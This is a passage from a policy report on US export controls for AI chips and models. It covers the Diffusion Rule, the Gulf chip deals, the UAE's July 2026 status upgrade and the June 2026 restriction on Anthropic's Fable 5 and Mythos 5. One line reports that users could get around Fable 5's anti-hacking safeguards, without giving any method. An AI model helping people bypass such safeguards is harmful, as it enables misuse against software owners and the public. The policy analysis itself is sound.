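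The UAE had more to gain from this than most middle-tier countries because its companies, unlike those in India or Malaysia, already needed licences. Harithas expected the UAE to welcome clearer terms and thought it was well placed to win operator status, since G42 had already cut its Chinese ties. G42's data-centre company had 406 megawatts planned for the near term, enough for perhaps 300,000 H100s after allowing for cooling, and an approved G42 could have filled most of it. But it was also planning 5 gigawatts across the Middle East in the longer term, far more than any allowance in the rule would have covered.

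### Keeping American cloud companies at home

Global operator status was open to companies based in the top tier, and its main purpose was to let the big American cloud companies build in most of the world without applying for each site. In return, global operators had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

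If Microsoft had 1.8 million H100s, it would have had to keep 900,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 450,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 126,000 in any one country, which is two and a half times the basic national cap. None of these chips would have counted towards that cap.

Oracle, a smaller company, had less room. It planned to spend $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably take it over the 7% limit. Once a company reached that limit, it had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* notes that the rule arguably made foreign expansion easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A Malaysian developer with an empty building and a large loan might well have rented the building to one of them instead of waiting for its own approval.

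The percentages were a response to the fear of relocation. They applied to everything a company owned, so an American company could not escape them by building in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas. At first they would have changed little, because the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and the top tier as a whole had more than three-quarters, according to SemiAnalysis data that Harithas cites. The limits would have mattered for new sites, which companies tend to build where electricity is cheap and permits come quickly.

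### The first control on model weights

The rule also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. No existing model met the criteria in January 2025, according to Winter-Levy.

Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, except for companies based in the top tier. Those companies could also have stored the weights in a middle-tier country if the data centre was secure enough. BIS would have presumed denial for companies based anywhere else. Microsoft could therefore have kept a frontier model's weights in a sufficiently secure data centre in Dubai, but G42 almost certainly could not.

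BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for model weights. If a French company trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American export controls, the weights would come under American jurisdiction even if the company's engineers and data centre were in France. In practice the company would have been exempt, but only because the United States had placed France in the top tier.

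The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. This avoided restricting a model when anyone could download a better one, but it also let Chinese developers loosen the American control by publishing stronger models.

The exemption gave developers in middle-tier countries a reason to publish their weights, although Harithas doubts that many could have used it. Few had enough chips of their own to train a model of that size, and a cloud company renting chips to them could not check in advance whether they would keep a promise to publish. The rule required approved operators to get BIS's permission before providing computing power for such training to companies based outside the top tier. Foreigners could still use finished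 American models over a network.

### The argument over the rule

Winter-Levy makes the best case for the rule. In January 2025 middle-tier countries had nowhere else to buy advanced AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced chips, and China was still smuggling foreign ones to meet its own needs. Washington could therefore ask for better security and less Chinese equipment in return for chips, as it had with G42, and most countries that wanted a large data centre would agree. Winter-Levy adds that this leverage might fade once China could make advanced chips at scale.

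The AI developer Anthropic took a similar view in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to BIS two weeks before the rule's withdrawal. It called the framework essential for competing with China and reducing smuggling, and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it. Anthropic had less to lose from the rule than Nvidia or Oracle because it sells access to models, which foreign customers could still buy.

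Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea", and both argued that it would give most of the world market to Chinese companies. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) made a similar but more measured argument that complicated limits on about 150 countries would reduce demand for American chips and encourage those countries to build computing systems without them.

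The companies' version of the argument was weak in the short term. Harithas, who was also critical of the rule, cites a projection that China would make 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies installed 14.3 million chips that were more powerful in the United States alone. American officials' later estimate of Chinese production was far lower, but even 1.8 million chips would have left China with few to spare for Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

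Harithas worried more about what middle-tier countries would do over the following decade. He expected them to use up their allowances, look for ways into the top tier and meanwhile invest in their own chips, which would be much worse than Nvidia's but good enough for narrower industrial uses. Developers there could also build on Chinese open-weight models, which need no licence. Countries could therefore reduce their dependence on the United States without buying any chips from Huawei.

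So the two sides were partly talking about different periods. Winter-Levy's argument is convincing for the three years that the caps covered, and Harithas's becomes stronger the longer the caps last. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS said it was not setting allowances for later years because security needs, world politics and the industry were all changing. That was sensible, but a government planning a power station and a data centre needs to know what it will be able to buy well beyond the first three years.

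The other objection was administrative. Harithas counts 19 requirements for an approved operator. The rule promised global operators a decision within 30 days of a complete application but set no deadline for national operators, which had to satisfy four government departments. Data centres are usually built with borrowed money, so a delay of a few months could be very expensive. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calls the design "highly interventionist" and says some of its ratios and caps defied market logic. Winter-Levy agreed that the rule would need competent officials to avoid long delays. BIS would have had to keep a running count of chips for well over a hundred countries.

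### Why the Trump administration dropped it

Harithas had thought Trump would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, because it was tough on China and gave Washington something to bargain with. Instead, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

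The complaint about second-tier status was a fair description of how Poland and India had reacted to their place on the list, or were likely to. Trump probably also had a more immediate reason to withdraw the rule. He was visiting the Gulf that week to announce large AI projects, and a cap of 50,000 H100s would have been hard to reconcile with them. Dropping the caps also let him offer each country its own terms instead of the single set the Biden administration had tried to write for everybody.

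The administration still aimed to keep American chips from China. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. It also published advice on how to spot chip diversion.

The Diffusion Rule's main duties never took effect, so it is evidence of what its supporters and critics expected from a cap on chip exports, but it can't show which of them were right. Nobody found out whether Malaysia would have turned to Huawei, or whether Australia would have won the data centres that Malaysia lost, as Harithas predicted. Some companies may have rushed orders or postponed projects between January and May 2025, but they would have been reacting to a rule that many of them hoped Trump would cancel.

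The announcement began the process of rescinding the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations because rescission still required a formal notice, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. In the meantime, BIS continued to license chips for the Gulf case by case, much as it had since 2023. The UAE and Saudi Arabia no longer faced a fixed limit on chip purchases, but they had also lost the promise of approval for any company that met a published list of conditions.

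## From May 2025: American chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The AI projects that Trump announced in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025 still depended on chip licences from BIS. BIS took another six months to approve any chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, the two companies at the centre of the plans.

### The May 2025 bargain

The largest project was a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 leads. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of this phase at $30 billion. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

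Under the preliminary agreement, the United Arab Emirates would import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year from 2025, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* by AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf. The Emirati company G42 had asked for 100,000 a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Most of the rest would have gone to American companies with data centres in the country.

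Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt is enough for roughly 500,000 chips. Humain's latest plans imply about 320,000 per gigawatt. On those figures, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold between 1.6 million and 2.5 million chips, equal to three to five years of imports at the agreed rate.

Saudi Arabia started with a smaller order, for 18,000 chips, placed by Humain. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, to be delivered over three years according to Just Security. The same month, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom with Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

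### Chips promised, licensed and delivered

BIS reportedly issued the first licences under the new bargain in October 2025, for American customers in the UAE. Microsoft said in November that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

The Gulf companies' own approvals came on 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. The department did not list the requirements, and Soliman, who supports the sales, urged it to publish them so that other buyers would know what to aim for. Just Security adds that the department reportedly approved the sales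 only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, so it was using the licence to seek investment as well as security.

The processing power of 35,000 GB300s equals that of about 133,000 H100s, or 2.7 times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap per country. But they use only about 100 megawatts, or 2% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

| Buyer | Promised or planned | Licensed | Delivered |
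|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year sought, out of 500,000 for the UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | A "first batch" of undisclosed size by July 2026 |
| American companies in the UAE | Most of the remaining 400,000 a year | Individual licences from autumn 2025; eight companies have needed none since July 2026 | Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025; no national total published |
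| Humain | 18,000 at first, then 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Some Nvidia chips from December 2025 and some AMD chips by August 2026, in undisclosed numbers |
| Qatar's QAI and American companies in Qatar | 300,000 by the end of 2028 | Commerce agreed in November 2026 to authorise all 300,000 | None reported |

The last column is the least certain, because companies publicise orders more readily than deliveries. For example, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain's AMD systems are serving customers, but they could contain hundreds or thousands of chips.

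In October 2026, Humain announced plans for about 27,000 Nvidia chips, less than 5% of its headline figure of 600,000. The large deployments would start in mid-2027. The chips would use up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Money may be part of the reason. The price in Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) implies that the whole company is worth about $5.3 billion. The 300,000 chips for Qatar cost "tens of billions of dollars", so 600,000 would cost several times what Humain is worth. Its other owner, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, could help pay, and Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public.

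### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the more favoured country group A:5, which consists mainly of close American allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also removed the UAE from groups D:3, for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, for missile technology.

BIS enforces the chip licence only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, apart from its separate rule for Chinese-owned buyers. The move alone would therefore have freed every other buyer in the UAE from the licence. To prevent that, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only a list of approved organisations:

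- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces. They can buy chips without a licence and can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for sensitive goods such as some satellites and military equipment. State-owned companies and government contractors do not count as agencies.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud company. They can buy chips without a licence but cannot use STA, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
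- **Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI**, with their subsidiaries. They can buy chips without a licence and use STA.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which usually help to review export licences, have no formal role.

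BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. It expects the whole rule to remove the need for only about 50 applications a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

Four days after the rule took effect, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Other countries would have to negotiate their own terms.

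### What safeguards remain

Just Security says the Emirati government and G42 have "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. Two law firms read the rule more narrowly. Squire Patton Boggs writes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the rule widens access to licence exceptions, whereas press reports described licence-free trade. Morgan Lewis stresses that most buyers of AI chips still need a licence.

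The rule names only G42 and Core42 and excludes other state-owned companies unless they win approval. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot pass chips on to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. The lawyers are therefore right about who benefits. Just Security describes the buyers too broadly when it writes that "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" can now buy millions of chips.

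Chinese companies in the UAE still need one too, as BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Mondaq. The end-use controls also remain.

Just Security is right that Washington has given up most of its supervision of the approved buyers. The rule sets no limit on how many chips they can buy and no security standard for the buildings that house the chips. Officials no longer review each order in advance, so they cannot attach conditions to it.

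This matters most for remote access. According to Just Security, the limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres were conditions in export licences, which approved buyers no longer need. The requirement that all end users be on the list probably does not replace those limits, because US regulations define an end user as the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses the goods, and a Chinese company that rents G42's chips over a network receives no goods. BIS addressed rented computing power again in a separate rule in November 2026.

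G42 does have a reason to behave well until April 2027. To keep its approval, it must either apply again or "become" an American company, a phrase the rule does not define. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In September 2026, The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported talks on such a sale. If the sale goes ahead, an American restriction will have helped move control of the Gulf's leading AI company to the United States.

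### What Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel want

BIS gave reasons for promoting the UAE but not for leaving out its neighbours. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's support for the American war against Iran and its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. In the rule's preamble, BIS also mentions the UAE's investment in the United States, its own export controls and its 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shared at the time.

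These reasons help explain why the UAE came before Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They explain less about Israel, which fought in the war. But Israel had less to gain on AI chips, because it belongs to group A:6 and its companies could already buy them without a licence. It lacks the wider access to military and other sensitive technology that comes with A:5.

Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one of them. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template.

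On 23 November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) American companies' data centres in Qatar would get 200,000 of the chips and QAI, the national AI company, 100,000. The published headings for Qatar's obligations cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers. The UAE's approved buyers have fewer obligations and no ceiling on the number of chips.

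Israel's new project did not need a deal of this kind. A week after the Qatari announcement, Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Adding this figure to Qatar's would be misleading, because it is a company's sales plan and not a government approval. Saudi Arabia's plans far exceed what its licence covers, and it has neither the UAE's exemption nor a multi-year allowance like Qatar's.

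### Is Washington securing a partner or losing its leverage?

Supporters of the sales want the Gulf to depend on American technology. Soliman argues that American cloud companies could use Gulf data centres to serve customers in Asia and Africa, and that a clear route to American chips would persuade developing countries to choose them over Chinese ones. He also thinks the United States needs computing power abroad to stay ahead of China, because the total amount available will decide who leads.

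The last argument assumes that the United States can rely on compute in Abu Dhabi much as it relies on compute in Texas. That is reasonable for a data center that Microsoft runs, at least in peacetime, but much less certain for one that G42 runs for its own customers. This is why the split between American and Gulf buyers matters. American companies were to get most of the UAE's chips and will get two-thirds of Qatar's.

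G42 broke with Chinese firms in 2023, before its agreement with Microsoft, and in February 2026 it announced a system for controlling the use of American chips in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Supporters can point to these steps as a real change in the UAE's behaviour. But the UAE took them while it still needed licences, so they are evidence that licensing worked, not that abolishing it for G42 was necessary.

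The threat that the UAE would otherwise turn to China is also weak for large data centres, because Huawei makes too few AI chips to equip them. Europe is a more likely alternative. Just Security notes that MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral, and that Saudi Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Refusing to sell chips to the Gulf states might have led them to invest more in France, and few people in Washington would consider that a security threat.

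Just Security's main objection is that Washington gave up control over compute and got little for it. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia. Washington can still regain some control, because BIS can change the list overnight and the UAE will keep needing newer chips. But BIS cannot take back the chips G42 has already installed, and an ally will resent losing a privilege more than having to wait for it.

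Model weights could also be stolen, because a developer that serves customers from Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of its model there. The Diffusion Rule would have made secure storage a condition of keeping the best closed models in the UAE. The July rule has no such condition, so the eight American companies' security depends largely on their own precautions. They have a strong commercial reason to protect the weights, though not necessarily against a determined foreign intelligence service.

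The sales have also raised suspicions of corruption. Before the November 2025 approvals, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, reportedly paid half a billion dollars for a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee says that G42's chief executive and general counsel then joined World Liberty's board, and that another G42 executive became an adviser to the company without leaving G42. The staff also cite reporting that G42 had moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm instead of giving them up.

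World Liberty and the White House have denied that the investment influenced chip policy. The order of events does not prove that it did, and the administration had other reasons to please the UAE, including the war. Still, a president whose family has received money from a buyer's chairman cannot easily convince people that officials judged the buyer on security grounds alone. These financial ties could also make the policy less durable. Just Security expected scrutiny to grow if Congress changed hands in November, as it did.

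### Iranian strikes and the cost of building

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. The company's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal by September.

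The UAE is now redesigning the campus. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead with extra protection and the remaining four to be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Spreading out the sites would make training a very large model harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would do little harm to a service that answers users' questions, since each site can work alone.

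G42 told Reuters that the campus was progressing as planned. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are finished and ready for testing. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the campus's full 5 gigawatts.

The war has probably hurt the economics more than the first buildings. Two of Just Security's contributors published a cost model in which a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. They then assumed that war would bring:

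- a delay of six months;
- a 10% rise in construction costs, leaving aside the computing equipment;
- insurance premiums of 0.5% of the capital cost each year.

With those changes, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below American ones.

The delay is probably the most expensive of the three. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $3 billion and the insurance $15 million a year. If its 35,000 chips each earned $3 an hour (an invented price), a six-month delay would lose the owner about $460 million in rent. The owner could recover some of it by running the chips for six months longer, but older chips would rent for less. The loss would also be smaller if the owner could put off paying for the chips.

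The UAE's advantage in speed was only two months to begin with, so the result depends heavily on how long the war delays construction. A lasting peace could restore the advantage, while another strike on a data centre could mean the assumed premium is far too low.

*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June predicted that big companies "aren't going to walk away" from their Gulf investments. That is easy to believe of companies that have already started construction, but new projects are a better test. Qatar's deal suggests that American companies still want to build in the region, although it permits them to import chips without requiring them to.

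### Staff and models

The UAE also depends on foreigners for AI work. Only around 15% of its AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel, according to a workforce report cited by Just Security. Where people studied is an imperfect measure of how readily they would leave, but an engineer who moved to Abu Dhabi for a job can usually find another one somewhere safer. G42 has about 20,000 employees but may not have enough who know how to train a frontier model.

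A country can save some of that work by building on an existing model. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, the best-known Emirati reasoning model. AGSI noted that industry researchers had praised it. The developers started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on worked solutions and on problems with answers that a computer could check. For each question, K2 Think made a plan, then produced several answers and kept the best one.

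Alibaba had already done the most compute-intensive part of the work by training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for a model with 32.5 billion parameters. The Emirati developers of K2 Think reported mathematics scores close to those of much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had appeared in the training data, and that K2 Think had several attempts at each problem while its competitors had one.

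A second version followed in January 2026, built on a 70-billion-parameter model the university had trained itself. This shows that the UAE can train a respectable model from scratch, as it had already done with its Falcon series, though a model of that size is much smaller than frontier models. Humain's Arabic model, ALLaM, has a similarly mixed history, with some early versions starting from Meta's Llama 2.

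K2 Think complicates the argument that chip sales keep the Gulf off Chinese technology. Its first version was built on Qwen, a Chinese model, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. The US government can make G42 remove Huawei equipment from a data centre, but anyone can download Qwen without a US licence.

Gulf governments may not need to build frontier models to get what they want from AI. Saudi officials were emphasising applications over new models even before the war, and G42 is developing banking tools with Spain's Santander. If that remains the priority, most Gulf chips will run existing models, many of them American, and the region will gain computing capacity without becoming a third centre of AI development.

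### Data centres under foreign law

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under foreign law, builds on the "data embassy". Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg under an agreement that gives them protections similar to an embassy's.

The Saudi draft goes further and proposes three arrangements. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, under its own law. A company could run a data centre for several customers under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Riyadh. An ordinary cloud provider in the kingdom could also let customers place their data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help carry out orders from that state's courts.

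If the law worked as intended, it would remove one obstacle to moving computing work from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Customers would still have to trust the Saudi government to honor the agreement, because the building, power supply and cables would all be on Saudi territory.

The arrangement would not free anyone from American law either. The data centre's chips would need the same export licence whichever country's law covered the data. If Amazon or Microsoft ran the site, the American CLOUD Act of 2018 could also require the company to hand over customer data in a criminal investigation. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* traces G42's work on secure systems partly to the UAE's dislike of that law. Bahrain has let foreign cloud customers keep their data under their home country's law since 2018, but that did not protect the data centres there from Iranian missiles.

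## June 2026: the United States restricts access to two AI models

Until June 2026, foreigners could use finished American AI models over a network without an export licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department claimed the power to stop them, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. Since then the government has relied on an officially voluntary review process whose rules it has not published.

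### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), giving officials until 1 August to design a voluntary review of powerful AI models before their release. The government would have up to 30 days to review each model, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

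A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking, and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted companies and agencies look for flaws in their own software.

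Officials then received a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply or face criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

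For this purpose, a foreign national is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a French engineer on a work visa in Texas counted as foreign while an American in Paris did not. Unlike American encryption companies in the 1990s, which could sell a weaker version abroad, Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

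Two weeks later Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. Reddie (2026) reported that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the public.

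On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with international partners still waiting |

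OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, also reached customers in stages. On 26 June the company said that it had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. It seems to have agreed to the request without receiving a formal order, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

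### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

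Neither provision mentions AI models. To rely on them, the department has to treat a model as something export law covers and treat its use as an export.

Export law covers goods, software and technology, and the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Lutnick did not identify in his letter what Fable 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown thinks this may have been the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

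Model weights would have been an easier target for export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put some weights on the control list before the Trump administration dropped the rule. But Fable 5's weights never left the servers that Anthropic used, so controlling them would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards.

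### Is using a model an export?

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that giving a foreign customer access to software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The customer sends in data and gets back a result, but the program stays on the provider's computer, so the provider is selling a service. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

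A separate rule, on "deemed exports", treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this rule to Anthropic's users. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access does not count. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

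The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to the model starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code, the form it can run. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy helps a French engineer in Texas more than it helps users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export in the ordinary sense.

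Another theory is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack, for example, might be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including for harmless tasks such as help with spreadsheets and homework. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

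### A licence requirement for every foreigner

The provision on military intelligence applies to a limited set of countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence showed a risk from foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners regardless of country or purpose.

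Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had already sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters often came before a public rule. They concerned sales to particular customers, mostly in China, so a chipmaker that received one could still sell to almost everyone else.

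A ban on users in China alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country. Officials might therefore want a worldwide requirement, but this does not show that the regulation allows one. The requirement also did not restrict Americans, who could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had found a way to keep it running for them. An American criminal could misuse a model with weak safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal could.

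On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that there had been no interagency review and that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said at a hearing in July that none was required, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licences.

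### The Remote Access Security Act and the Legion lawsuit

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) explains that the bill would let Commerce require a licence before foreigners use controlled items over a network. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the Senate vote as pending.

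Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. It is decent evidence of what most House members believed in January. It is weaker evidence of what the 2018 act means, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Even if the Senate passed it, the government would still have to establish that a particular model was a controlled item. (BIS issued its own remote-access rule in November 2026, but that rule concerns chips and servers.)

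On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

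Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to order, although they make exceptions when the government could easily repeat its action. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, did not challenge the directive in court. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster results by negotiating. That is probably good advice for one company, but if every company follows it, no court will decide whether the government has this power.

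### The argument between the government and Anthropic

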